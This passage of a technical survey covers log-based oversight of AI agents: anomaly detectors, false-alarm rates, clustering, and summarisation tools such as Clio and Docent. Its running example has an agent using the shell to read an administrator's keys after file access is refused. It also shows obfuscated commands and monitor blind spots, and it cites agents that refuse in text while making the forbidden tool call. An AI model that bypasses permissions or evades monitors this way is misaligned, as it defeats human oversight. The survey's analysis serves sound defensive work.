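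Le and Zhang ran each detector with four parsers. On BGL, LogAnomaly's F1 was 0.48 with Drain and 0.70 with IPLoM, but LogRobust's was 0.97 with Drain and 0.83 with IPLoM. On Spirit, DeepLog's specificity was 0.10 with Drain and 0.55 with IPLoM. Le and Zhang attribute the poorer results with Drain to its many extra templates, which cause errors in detectors that predict the next event. Detectors that use the wording of templates are less affected, because an extra template usually has nearly the same words as an existing one.

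Xiao and colleagues also found that changing the parser or its threshold changed the average precision of their best detector by up to 0.12 in their test on BGL by time. They cite earlier work which found that a parser's accuracy doesn't predict how well detection will work. A reviewer therefore has to test the parser and detector together rather than just choose the parser with the highest score.

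### Detectors that use language models

About two thirds of the work covered in Ma and colleagues' review of language models in log analysis is on anomaly detection or parsing. A language model can judge an unfamiliar message by its meaning. Recent detectors, like parsers, use the model selectively to limit computing costs.

KRONE first divides each run into smaller parts. A language model identifies the component, action and outcome in each template. In "Open session started", for example, the component is "session", the action is "open" and the outcome is "started". KRONE then describes a run by the order of its components, the order of actions within each component and the order of outcomes within each action. If a login normally goes from session to authentication to communication, a run that skips authentication has an unusual order of components. A request that never receives a response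 is an anomaly within one component.

KRONE checks whether each of these short sequences occurred in the normal training runs. If a sequence did not, KRONE sends a summary to the language model with up to five similar normal examples, and the model classifies the sequence as normal or anomalous. One anomalous sequence is enough to flag the run. Like the parsers that cache templates, KRONE stores each classification and reuses it when the same sequence appears again.

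Ma, Liu and colleagues tested KRONE on three public logs and one from ByteDance's cloud service. The table compares the F1 of whole-run matching, KRONE with matching alone and the full method, and gives the full method's precision:

| Log | Anomalous runs | F1, whole-run matching | F1, KRONE without language model | F1, full KRONE | Precision, full KRONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 2.8% | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
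| BGL | 9.5% | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Thunderbird | 0.48% | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| ByteDance | 16.7% | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement comes from dividing the runs into parts, which recur more often than whole runs. The language model mainly removes false alarms, and it helps most on Thunderbird. On the public logs, the number of calls to the model was 1.1% to 3.3% of the number of test runs.

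These results answer the criticisms only in part. KRONE reduces false alarms, which were the main weakness of simple matching, and the ByteDance log is a new test. But that log has only 1,800 runs, and the other three logs are the old public ones. The paper gives the proportions of its data splits but doesn't mention whether they follow time order. It cuts BGL and Thunderbird into sliding windows, which can overlap, so a random split could have put the same lines in both training and test data. Xiao and colleagues separated runs with identical event counts, but the tests reported for KRONE don't.

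Some of the competing detectors also performed suspiciously badly. On the ByteDance log, LogAnomaly and LogRobust both had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2083, exactly what a detector would score by flagging every run, since 300 of the 1,440 test runs were anomalous. DeepLog's F1 on HDFS was 0.49, compared with 0.91 in Le and Zhang's test. KRONE's comparison used only 1% of HDFS for training, which suits a method designed to learn from few runs. The results are stronger evidence that KRONE improves on simple matching than that it beats other detectors.

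*Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (Peng, Chathoth and Lee, 2025) presents EnrichLog, a detector that works on original log lines instead of templates, because one template can cover both normal and abnormal events. EnrichLog first uses a short prompt to set aside lines that are clearly normal. For the rest, it gives the language model similar past lines, each with its label and a short explanation. Peng and colleagues report consistent improvements over five other methods on four public logs. EnrichLog doesn't need training, but it does need labelled examples, and because it judges each line separately, it can miss anomalies that lie only in the order of lines.

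Research still relies heavily on the same logs. The detector *ContraLog* (February 2026) again uses HDFS, BGL and Thunderbird. *KRONE* and *Try with Simpler* (2023) are unusual in adding industrial data. The latter tests an improved form of PCA on three public logs and on data from a university's network centre and a motor company. None of these logs records an AI agent, so the scores are weak evidence of how the detectors would perform on free text written by a model.

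### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is very rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 runs are harmful. A detector finds 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs:

- real alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- all alarms: 10,098
- precision: 99 / 10,098 ≈ 0.0098

Only about one alarm in 102 is real. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need more than 800 hours to read them all. Precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate:

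| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 0.09 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 0.50 |

Raising recall from 99% to 100% would add one real alarm and barely change the precision.

The same detector would look excellent on a typical benchmark. If 10% of the million runs were harmful, it would raise 99,000 real alarms and 9,000 false ones, a precision of 0.92. KRONE's results on Thunderbird imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 0.4% of normal runs. At that rate, it would raise about 4,000 false alarms in the original example, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

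Rare anomalies can also make it harder for a detector to learn. When Le and Zhang lowered the share of anomalies in HDFS from 15% to 0.1%, LogRobust's F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.51. Its specificity rose slightly, but its recall fell by half, probably because it had so few anomalies to learn from.

Running a second detector on the flagged runs can reduce false alarms. If it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs and its errors are independent of the first detector's, only about 100 false alarms remain. But two detectors that both look for rare templates tend to make the same mistakes, so the reduction may be much smaller.

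### Clustering the alarms

False alarms often have a few common causes, such as a software update that adds a harmless message to thousands of runs. Clustering the alarms lets a reviewer deal with similar ones together. If the 10,098 alarms form 200 clusters and the reviewer reads one run from each, reading time falls by 98%, to about 17 hours. Clustering can also help with real alarms, since a reviewer who confirms one can look for others like it in the same cluster.

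A harmful run can end up in a large cluster of harmless ones. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 runs, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer who reads one run at random has a 1% chance of finding a harmful one. Reading 20 raises the chance to about 18%, and reaching 95% requires reading about 260. Reading the most typical run, as with LogCluster, may be worse than choosing one at random.

Dismissing a cluster is also riskier than dismissing a single alarm, especially if the software then hides similar alarms. In the example, the reviewer would lose 10 of the 99 detected cases at once, and nobody would see later cases of the same kind. Sampling dismissed clusters from time to time would reduce this risk but give reviewers more to read.

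### When misbehaviour is common

All of these detectors can miss harmful behaviour that occurs often in the records they learn from. Suppose an agent responds to refused reads by using the shell in 3% of the runs in those records. A detector for new templates will not flag this because the templates are already known, and a detector for short sequences will not flag it because the relevant windows are already stored. Either detector would miss the behaviour after learning from a single run that contained it. PCA may treat the extra shell commands as normal variation. DeepLog will accept the shell command if it is among the nine most likely events after a refusal, which is quite possible at 3%.

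Developers try to avoid this by training only on normal runs, as in KRONE and DeepLog, but someone has to identify those runs first. Engineers or other experts have already done so for the public logs. With a new agent, the overseer may be using a detector because nobody has read the runs yet.

Le and Zhang tested the effect of errors in this selection. They put some anomalies back into the training data for detectors that learn only from normal runs, and relabelled some anomalies as normal for the others. With 1% of such errors on HDFS, LogAnomaly's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.90, while LogRobust's fell by 37%. With 10%, LogRobust's F1 was 0.16. The many identical runs in HDFS probably made the effect larger, because a wrong label on one run can contradict the correct labels on its copies.

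Comparing an agent's records with a different set of records, as LogCluster and Hodoscope do, can reveal common misbehaviour. But comparing versions of an agent will not reveal misbehaviour that every version shares, such as using the shell to get around refusals.

A fixed rule doesn't depend on frequency. For the agent in the running example, a rule that flags any access to a file outside `/work/data` would catch lines C and D even if they occurred in every run. But someone has to think of the rule beforehand, and the rule has to check the original paths, which masking removes.

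## Writing summaries that a person can check

Clustering and anomaly detection reduce how much a reviewer has to read, but they don't describe what happened. A summary does, but it is of little use for oversight unless the reviewer can check it against the log. Summaries are easiest to check when they contain only counts and lines copied from the log. A language model can describe events in plain sentences, including events recorded in an agent's free text, but it can get them wrong.

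### Count tables

A count table has one row for each template. It usually gives the number of lines, the times of the first and last one, a representative line and the change since the previous period. This invented example covers a Tuesday in the log of an agent that analyses data files and writes reports on them:

| Template | Lines | First and last | Representative line | Change from Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
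| `read file [*] ok [*] bytes` | 4,812 | 00:02–23:57 | `read file /work/data/a.csv ok 1042 bytes` | +22 |
| `write report [*] ok` | 117 | 00:09–14:02 | `write report /work/out/r7.md ok` | −81 |
| `read file [*] failed permission denied` | 41 | 14:05–14:31 | `read file /work/data/c.csv failed permission denied` | +39 |
| `run shell cat [*] exit [*]` | 6 | 14:12–14:33 | `run shell cat /home/admin/keys.txt exit 0` | new |

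The table reduces 4,976 lines to four rows, and its times are as informative as its counts. The agent wrote its last report at 14:02, the refusals began three minutes later, and the first shell command followed at 14:12. Perhaps someone changed the file permissions and the agent looked for a way around them. To confirm this, a reviewer would have to open the lines and check whether they come from the same runs.

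Small changes in small counts mean little. If a template occurs at random twice a day on average, it will occur four or more times on about one day in seven. In a log with 500 such templates, about 70 would reach at least double their average on any given day. Most counts also rise when the agent does more runs, so it is often better to compare lines per run.

The representative line can hide an important exception. If one of the 4,812 successful reads were line C, which records a read of the administrator's keys, the table would look the same. An extra column could list the folders in each row with their counts, here 4,811 for `/work/data` and one for `/home/admin`. This works for values that fall into a few categories, but not for text that differs every time.

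### Summaries made of original lines

An extractive summary consists of lines that software selects from the log. Gomes Ferreira Bertalan (2026), in *Using Language Models for Knowledge Mining of Software Logs*, selects them by topic. His method first combines three measures of the distance between each pair of lines:

M = αM_text + βM_var + γM_close

M_text compares the wording, M_var compares the parameters Drain identified, and M_close compares the lines' positions in the log. The weights α, β and γ determine how much each measure counts.

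Comparing parameters could help with the key file. Suppose the log contains enough shell commands for Drain to recognise the parameters in line D. Line C then has the parameters `/home/admin/keys.txt` and `411`, and line D has `/home/admin/keys.txt` and `0`. They share one of three distinct values, so their Jaccard distance (1 minus the similarity) is 0.67. Lines A and C share none, so their distance is 1, and C is closer to D than to A.

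The method then clusters the lines with k-medoids, which is similar to k-means but uses an actual line as the centre of each cluster. The topic model BERTopic finds the words that characterise each cluster. The summary consists of the lines that share the most words with their cluster's topic. Gomes Ferreira Bertalan reports that the method outperformed earlier ones on several public datasets.

Extractive summaries can't contain invented events, because every line comes from the log. But the selected lines are typical ones, like LogCluster's representatives, so a summary would probably omit a single read of the key file.

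### Scoring a summary by its wording

Researchers often score summaries with ROUGE, a family of measures that compare a summary with a reference summary, usually written by a person. ROUGE-1 calculates precision, recall and F1 over single words. Recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the summary.

Suppose the reference summary is "agent read key file after permission error". The summary "agent read data file after permission error" shares six of its seven words and gets a ROUGE score of 0.86, although it names the wrong kind of file. The summary "credentials opened once access was refused" is correct but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. ROUGE therefore has the same weakness as comparing log lines by their n-grams.

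This matters more when a language model writes the summary in its own words. In *Summary Cycles*, Block, Chen and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to summarise records of people's clicks and searches during an intelligence-analysis exercise. Sessions averaged 13,788 tokens, but the model accepted only 4,096, so they turned each event into a short sentence and divided each session into ten segments. The model then summarised the segments one at a time, with its earlier summaries as context.

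The study scored the final summaries with ROUGE and several similar measures, and checked their factual accuracy. Naming the intended audience or giving an example made little difference. But the study covered only three sessions, and one author wrote all the manual references.

*LLMLogAnalyzer* (Cai, Ryan and Karie, 2025) shortens the log with Drain instead. It gives the language model the parsed events when a question covers the whole log, and searches by keyword, event type or meaning when the question is narrower. The search by meaning returns only the two most similar passages, so the answer can miss relevant events elsewhere. Cai and colleagues report gains of 39% to 68% over general chatbots such as ChatGPT, depending on the task.

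### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built Clio to find out how people use them without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe its stages:

1. **Extracting attributes.** A small language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Ordinary software works out simple attributes, such as the number of messages.
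2. **Clustering.** Clio embeds the answers to one question and groups them with k-means, often into thousands of clusters.
3. **Naming.** A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster, then writes a title and a short description.
4. **Building a hierarchy.** The model groups the clusters under broader headings, and those under still broader ones.
5. **Exploring.** Analysts browse the result as a map or a tree. They can colour the clusters by another attribute, such as language.

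Titles become less informative higher up the hierarchy. In a public dataset, one user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model, and another asked which concepts are real in one philosophical sense but not in another. Both conversations end up under the top-level heading "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

Clio protects privacy at four points. The model leaves private details out of its answers, the software drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, the model that names the clusters also omits private details, and another model removes any cluster description that still contains private details. When Tamkin and colleagues audited the results for 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters.

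For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster size or the final privacy check. Authorised staff can then trace a cluster to individual accounts and read flagged conversations, while other users of Clio see only the clusters.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens each. Agent transcripts can be far longer. At the same prices, reading 100,000 transcripts of 100,000 tokens each just once would cost about $2,500.

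Clio can also reveal mistakes by other detectors. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged conversations in that cluster. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Clusters where they disagreed included requests for help with job applications and questions about Dungeons & Dragons, which the classifiers had often flagged wrongly.

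### What the validation of Clio covers

Tamkin and colleagues checked the stages by hand, using both ordinary conversations and ones that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. They also ran Clio on conversations that a language model had written about known topics.

| Check | Sample | Ordinary | Flagged or concerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate conversation summaries | 200 conversations | 93% | 98% |
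| Accurate cluster titles | 183 clusters | 99% | 96% |
| Artificial conversations in the correct top-level category | 38,964 conversations | 94% | 84% |

In addition, an average of 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

The first row is based on 100 conversations of each type, so the true figure for ordinary ones could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. Most errors were omissions from long conversations on several topics, which is a concern for summarising agent transcripts because they are often long and varied. When the model left something out, it usually kept the more harmful requests. Most inaccurate titles for flagged clusters described the type of harm too generally.

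The test with artificial conversations was easier than real use because Tamkin and colleagues gave Clio the correct top-level categories, and it only had to assign its own clusters to them. The 94% therefore measures how well Clio sorts conversations into known categories, and is little evidence of whether it would discover an unexpected one.

They also warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

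### Changes to Clio since 2024

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. The groups wrote their own questions but never saw the conversations.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions. A poorly worded question can produce misleading categories, and Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. But some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because people use the two differently. Anthropic withheld all results for one question because it strongly suspected the wording was at fault.

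Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks what went wrong in a conversation, the model will name a problem even when there was none. Questions therefore need an option such as "nothing notable". The appendix also warns that a cluster's title can sound worse than its typical conversation, because the naming instructions favour clear descriptions of harm. For example, ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice".

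Cluster sizes are also unreliable, because two runs on the same data produce different groups. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of those on Claude.ai cover several topics. Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories to measure how common a behaviour is, and using open-ended clusters only to explore what each category contains.

The published accuracy figures apply only to clusters by topic. An overseer of agents would usually want clusters that depend on judgements about the model's behaviour, and Anthropic did not validate those.

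The privacy protections are also disputed. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio and found that its layers of protection can fail together and provide no formal guarantee.

### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. To monitor its use, the company developed hierarchical summarisation, which Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described in February 2025. It has two levels:

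1. A language model summarises each interaction, meaning one input to Claude and its response. The input can include hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and the summary has only a few hundred. It records what the user wanted, any effects in the real world and details such as the language.
2. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary. This describes the different kinds of activity and any potential harm, and cites representative interactions.

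The model also assigns a level of harm, which determines what staff review. It must flag the known harms described in its instructions and anything else that is clearly harmful. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions didn't specifically cover.

Anthropic staff compared interaction summaries with the originals and rated them on a four-point scale from "Yes" to "No". They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine harm. These results are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), a model from 2024, so they may not apply to current models or to much longer agent runs. Sumers and colleagues don't report how many summaries the staff rated.

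Even if only 2% of summaries omit something important, a user with 300 interactions would have about six such summaries. The usage summary can't restore what they left out, because the model writes it without access to the original interactions.

Usage summaries were harder to assess because they contain broader conclusions. A reviewer read the summary and, if it seemed to show a violation, checked the interactions it cited and a random sample of the others. Sumers and colleagues found the summaries highly reliable in practice but gave no figures. This procedure is good at catching false accusations but much worse at catching summaries that make harmful activity look innocent, because reviewers don't check the interactions behind those.

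### Why a click farm appears only in the aggregate

A click farm generates fake clicks on advertisements to earn money from advertisers. Sumers and colleagues use it as an example of harm that may not be visible in any single interaction.

Suppose one account sends 400 requests in a day, and each asks Claude to open a page and click a button. Any of these could come from a developer testing a website. A classifier that judges each request separately might give every one a harm score of 0.02 out of 1. The average for the account would also be 0.02, so the account would not stand out.

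Summaries can preserve details that the scores leave out, such as which page Claude opened and what the button did. Together, the 400 summaries might show that every button was an advertisement, that these were spread across 30 unrelated websites, and that the user never asked whether a page worked. A website tester would be unlikely to behave like this.

The pattern is visible only if the interaction summaries include those details. If all 400 read "the user asked Claude to click a button", the click farm and the tester look identical.

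How the software groups the summaries also matters. If the operator used 400 accounts with one click each, no user's summary would show the pattern. Clio is better suited to finding such patterns because it compares conversations across accounts. In one case, it found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, found coordinated abuse and removed the accounts.

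### Searching transcripts with Docent

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, starts with a question about behaviour. In *Introducing Docent*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) presented it as a way to find unexpected behaviour and faulty tasks in agent transcripts within minutes.

In the current version, described in Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a database query selects the transcripts, for example 100 failed runs. A language model reads each transcript separately and answers a question such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why. The model then reads all 100 answers together and groups them by cause. A user can repeat this within each group until the causes are specific enough to act on.

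Because the question comes before the clustering, the groups reflect the behaviour of interest more than the subject of the task. But behaviour that the question doesn't cover will probably not appear in the answers. A vague question also produces inconsistent answers, so Transluce provides a tool that helps users turn a term such as "cheating" into detailed criteria.

Docent records these steps as a plan that users can inspect. According to Transluce's *Search and clustering*, the model's answers can include clickable links to the transcript. But each step can cite only the material it received directly, as Transluce's *Docent Agent* explains. If the final step reads 100 answers, it can cite those answers but not the transcripts behind them. A reviewer then has to go back through the plan to reach the original text.

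An experiment can sometimes confirm a finding. Docent revealed that agents were trying to use software packages that were missing from InterCode, a set of test tasks. After Transluce added the packages, GPT-4o solved 78% of the tasks, up from 68.6%. The improvement is much stronger evidence than a plausible summary, because it shows that the missing packages had caused some of the failures.

### Invented content, omissions and misleading labels

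Summaries written by language models can contain invented content, omit something important, or use a label that fits most members of a cluster but not the one that matters. Links to the original lines help with all three problems, but each problem requires a different kind of link.

Every sentence in a summary needs a link to the log lines that support it, so that a reviewer can catch invented content. Suppose a summary of the five example lines reads, "The agent deleted a temporary file." None of the lines records a deletion, so a reviewer who follows the link will see the mistake. Software can check that the cited line exists and that any path or number in the sentence also appears in that line. But it can't reliably judge whether the line supports the sentence, and a link to a real but irrelevant line may make an invention more convincing.

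Links from sentences to lines don't reveal omissions, because an event that the summary leaves out has no sentence to link from. Suppose the summary reads, "The agent read data files and met one permission error," with links to A, B and E. The reviewer also needs a list of the lines that no sentence cites, here C and D. In a long log this list would include almost every line, so it is more practical to show a table that counts uncited lines by template and folder. Even a single uncited line from `/home/admin` would then have its own entry. Reading a random sample of uncited lines can also reveal common omissions, but it will usually miss rare ones.

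A misleading label is harder to notice than a wrong one because it is mostly correct. Suppose a cluster called "Reading data files" contains 1,000 actions, and in two of them the agent read the key file. The label fits 99.8% of the cluster, and a link to a typical example would seem to confirm it. The reviewer needs links to all the actions, with the most unusual first, such as those involving a rare folder or those furthest from the cluster's centre. Anthropic warns that labels can also exaggerate, and reading a few typical actions is the better check for that.

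All of these checks require access to the original lines. The outside researchers who used Anthropic Insights didn't have that access, for privacy reasons. If a company keeps its summaries for five years but deletes the lines after six months, the minimum retention period under the EU AI Act, nobody will be able to check most of those summaries.

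## When similar text is not similar behaviour

Two actions by an agent are similar in behaviour if they have similar effects. An effect includes what the agent read, changed, sent or ran, whose authority it used and which task it was working on. Log lines usually name the operation, but the authority and the task often appear elsewhere in the records, or nowhere. With the task from the running example, the effects of the five lines are:

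| Line | Operation | Object | Result | Part of the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | read | data files | contents returned | yes |
| C | read | administrator's keys | contents returned | no |
| D | read, through the shell | administrator's keys | contents returned | no |
| E | read | data file | refused | yes |

Which lines count as similar depends on what the reviewer wants to know:

| Question | Groups |
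|---|---|
| Did the agent see any secrets? | {C, D} and {A, B, E} |
| Which tool did it use? | {A, B, C, E} and {D} |
| What did the operating system refuse? | {E} and {A, B, C, D} |

Grouping by template gives {A, B, C}, {D} and {E}, which doesn't match any of these. The last column of the first table also depends on information outside the log. If someone had asked the agent to replace the administrator's keys, line C would be as ordinary as line A, even though the text of line C would be unchanged.

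Which steps to compare across whole runs also depends on the question being asked. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether different models have the same habits. It ignores the tools that every successful model used for a task, because an agent can't cancel a flight, for example, without calling the cancellation tool. Including these tools raised the measured similarity to a reference model by 12 percentage points on average for three models from other companies. But someone investigating what happened to a customer's booking would need to include the cancellation.

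### Why one threshold can't prevent both errors

Grouping C with A and B is a merge error if the reviewer is looking for secrets, and separating C from D is a split error. Lowering the similarity threshold groups more pairs, which removes split errors but adds merge errors. Raising it does the opposite. A threshold can prevent both only if

lowest similarity between texts with the same behaviour > highest similarity between texts with different behaviour

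The masked example lines fail this test completely. The word-pair similarity is 0 between C and D and 1 between A and C.

Keeping the paths doesn't solve the problem. The following table uses three-character n-grams to compare two shell commands with `cat /home/admin/keys.txt`. In this example, `keys.txt` is the only file in its folder that matches `k*.txt`.

| Command | Effect | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
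| `rm /home/admin/keys.txt` | deletes the keys | 0.79 |
| `cd /home/admin && cat k*.txt` | prints the keys | 0.41 |

A threshold of 0.4 groups all three commands, so it merges reading with deleting. A threshold of 0.6 still groups the deletion with the original command but separates the other command that prints the keys, so both errors occur. A threshold of 0.8 separates all three, leaving only the split error.

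A high similarity threshold produces more clusters to read, but it is safer for rare and serious events. A split error only makes the reviewer read about the same behaviour twice, while a merge error can hide an event completely.

### One template can have several labels

Merge errors also occur in public logs. Peng and colleagues selected lines from BGL, the supercomputer log, whose templates cover both normal and anomalous lines. This subset had 2,415 anomalous lines and 2,766 normal ones. A detector that uses only the template can't distinguish between lines that share one. If it flagged every line, its F1 would be 0.64.

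The paper's own detector, EnrichLog, reads the original lines and had an F1 of 0.92 on this subset with the language model Mistral-7B, compared with 0.99 on an ordinary sample of BGL lines. Two other detectors that use the original lines scored 0.79 and 0.67 with the same model, and the weaker one flagged nearly everything. A detector therefore needs information about which details matter as well as the original text.

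To find out how common such cases are, Wittkopp, Wiesner and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data*, distinguish three kinds of anomaly. A template anomaly has unusual fixed wording, an attribute anomaly has an unusual parameter, and a contextual anomaly is unusual only because of the lines around it. Line C would be an attribute anomaly. For each template, they calculate

score = anomalous lines with the template / all lines with the template

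A score of 1 means the template never occurs in normal lines. Parameters and contexts are scored in a similar way. The table gives the number of templates in three logs. For Thunderbird and Spirit, it covers only the first 5 million lines.

| Log | Templates in normal lines | Templates in anomalous lines | Templates in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderbird | 969 | 17 | 3 |
| Spirit | 1,121 | 23 | 5 |
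| BGL | 802 | 58 | 10 |

In Thunderbird and Spirit, more than 99% of anomalous lines have a template that never occurs in normal lines, so the template is enough to identify them. In BGL, the figure is only about 80%. Most of the rest, 68,372 lines, also have no parameter or context that occurs only with anomalies.

Wittkopp and colleagues found no attribute anomalies in BGL, even with a low threshold, so it is unclear which details in the original lines helped EnrichLog. The two teams may have configured their parsers differently, which would change what counts as a parameter.

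### The same effect in different words

Split errors are common when an agent writes commands or code, because there are many ways to get the same result. For example, this command also prints the key file:

`python3 -c "print(open('/home/'+'admin/keys.txt').read())"`

The full path never appears in one piece, so a search for `/home/admin/keys.txt` would miss it.

Researchers who study duplicated code usually distinguish four types. The first three are exact copies, copies with renamed variables, and copies with some lines added, removed or changed. The fourth is programs that do the same thing but may share almost no text. Comparing text works well for copies but poorly for the fourth type, which software can find only by analysing what the code does or by running it. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing. Running both on the same inputs can reveal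 a difference, but can't rule one out on other inputs.

An embedding model may place two short commands close together because both print a file. But it may also place a command that reads a file close to one that deletes it, since both concern the same file. If the log contains only a script's name, the embedding can't capture what the script does.

Ordinary programs change their wording too, when developers edit the logging statements:

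- *EvLog* (2023) compared versions 2.4.0 and 3.0.3 of Spark, the data-processing system. Nearly 24% of the logging statements had changed, which affected almost 10% of the messages.
- *ReLog* (2026) traced the history of logging statements in ten projects. Developers had modified more than 20% of them at least once, though most of these only once. Temporary edits that developers never saved to the project's history don't appear in these figures.
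- *The Sense of Logging in the Linux Kernel* (2022) counted 211,437 changes to logging statements between versions 4.3 and 5.3. About 46% were additions, 29% deletions and 25% updates to existing statements.
- *FlexParser* (2021) gives a figure of 36% for the share of log messages in Google's systems that change at least once.

These figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. The effect also depends on the type of change. Rewording a message causes a split error, because the same event gets a new template. Adding a log statement changes the counts and sequences of events, even if the program behaves as it did before. Deleting one can leave an action with no record.

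Embeddings are most useful for grouping reworded messages, such as "permission denied" and "access refused", but they may also group messages that differ in one important word, such as "access granted" and "access refused".

### Order, context and combined steps

The same log line can be harmless or a sign of trouble, depending on where it appears. Wittkopp and colleagues give the example of a program that records "Send mail" before "Start mail service". Each message is normal by itself, but the mail service should start first. Embedding each line separately doesn't reveal the problem, because the text of "Send mail" is the same in either order.

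Their measure of context is the set of templates in the preceding ten lines. In BGL, more than 91% of the anomalies had a context that was more common among anomalies than among normal lines. In Thunderbird, the share was at most 13%. A set doesn't record order, so this measure would show that the mail service never started but not that two of the ten lines had swapped places. Ma and colleagues' KRONE does check the order.

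An embedding of a whole run can contain information about context, but simple methods often lose the order of the steps. *Divergent Paths* tested how much order matters for predicting whether an agent will succeed. One classifier counted how often each kind of step occurred in a run, and another also counted pairs of successive steps. Counting pairs improved the AUROC by more than 0.01 in only one of nine combinations of model and benchmark. This is weak evidence about oversight, where it may matter whether an agent opened the key file before or after a refusal, even if order rarely affects whether it completes a customer's request.

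Steps that are harmless separately can also be harmful together, as with the click farm. Suppose an agent reads a customer list to write a report, compresses a file and uploads a file to a website. Each step may be part of its normal work, but if the uploaded file is the compressed customer list, the agent has disclosed personal data. Embedding the steps separately would place each one near ordinary reads, compressions and uploads.

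The reviewer needs to know whether data passed from one step to the next. Yang and colleagues check whether a value in one tool call also appeared in the result of an earlier one. A language model then judges whether the agent took the value from there, since dates and other common values can match by chance. In a sample of 50 links the model had accepted, human annotators agreed with 96%. This evaluation did not measure how many links the method missed. The method would probably miss the customer list, because compression changes the text completely.

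### What agents write and what they do

An agent's messages can contradict its actions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes cases where a model refuses a request in text but still makes the forbidden tool call. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to access patient records, yet request them from a database. The paper cites an earlier study in which a browser agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the model had refused the same requests in chat.

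Two runs can contain the same message, "I can't help with accessing patient records", even though in one of them the agent also opens the records. Even a perfect embedding model will give both messages the same vector, so the reviewer has to compare the tool calls separately. If software embeds messages and tool calls together, a long refusal can outweigh a short call.

Some actions leave no text in the log. If an agent runs `python3 report.py`, its log may contain only that command and an exit code, even if the script opens 300 files and contacts a server. If someone changes the script between two runs, the log lines can be identical even though the effects are completely different. No comparison of these lines, whether by template, n-gram or embedding, can reveal the difference.

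### Comparing agents by text and by actions

Yang and colleagues compared 18 models with a reference model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on simulated customer-service tasks. A language model scored how similar each model's messages were to the reference model's on a scale from 1 to 5. A separate measure compared their tool use, including which optional tools they called and whether they checked a record after changing it.

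Across the 16 models not from Anthropic, similarity in wording had a correlation of 0.49 with similarity in tool use (p = 0.054). Wording therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in tool-use similarity. Simple overlap of word pairs does about as well, with a correlation of 0.48 calculated from the paper's published scores.

Individual models differed more between wording and tool use. DeepSeek V3.1 without extended reasoning ranked fourth of the 16 models for similar wording but third from last for similar tool use. Gemini 3 Pro ranked third from last for similar wording and fifth for similar tool use.

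The team also trained a smaller model on 200 runs by Claude, then compared it with both Claude and DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the training. The smaller model's wording became more similar to R1's, with the score rising from 2.00 to 2.81, but its tool use became less similar, falling from 0.64 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues think the training only made the model's replies more fluent.

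Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared runs of the same task. For each of 478 tasks, they recorded one main run and three others by the same model, then tested whether agreement among the runs predicted the success of the main one. They repeated this with five models. The average AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, was:

| What the runs had to agree on | Average AUROC |
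|---|---|
| Final message | 0.60 |
| Types of action | 0.71 |
| Outcome, as judged by a language model | 0.69 |

The advantage of comparing actions is probably smaller than it looks, because the study used the best of four methods for comparing actions for each combination of model and dataset, but only one method for comparing final messages. Many individual results were also uncertain by about ±0.1.

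Another weakness of the action measures was that they compared only the type of action, such as which tool the agent called, and ignored the arguments. They would therefore treat lines A and C as the same action, as a template does.

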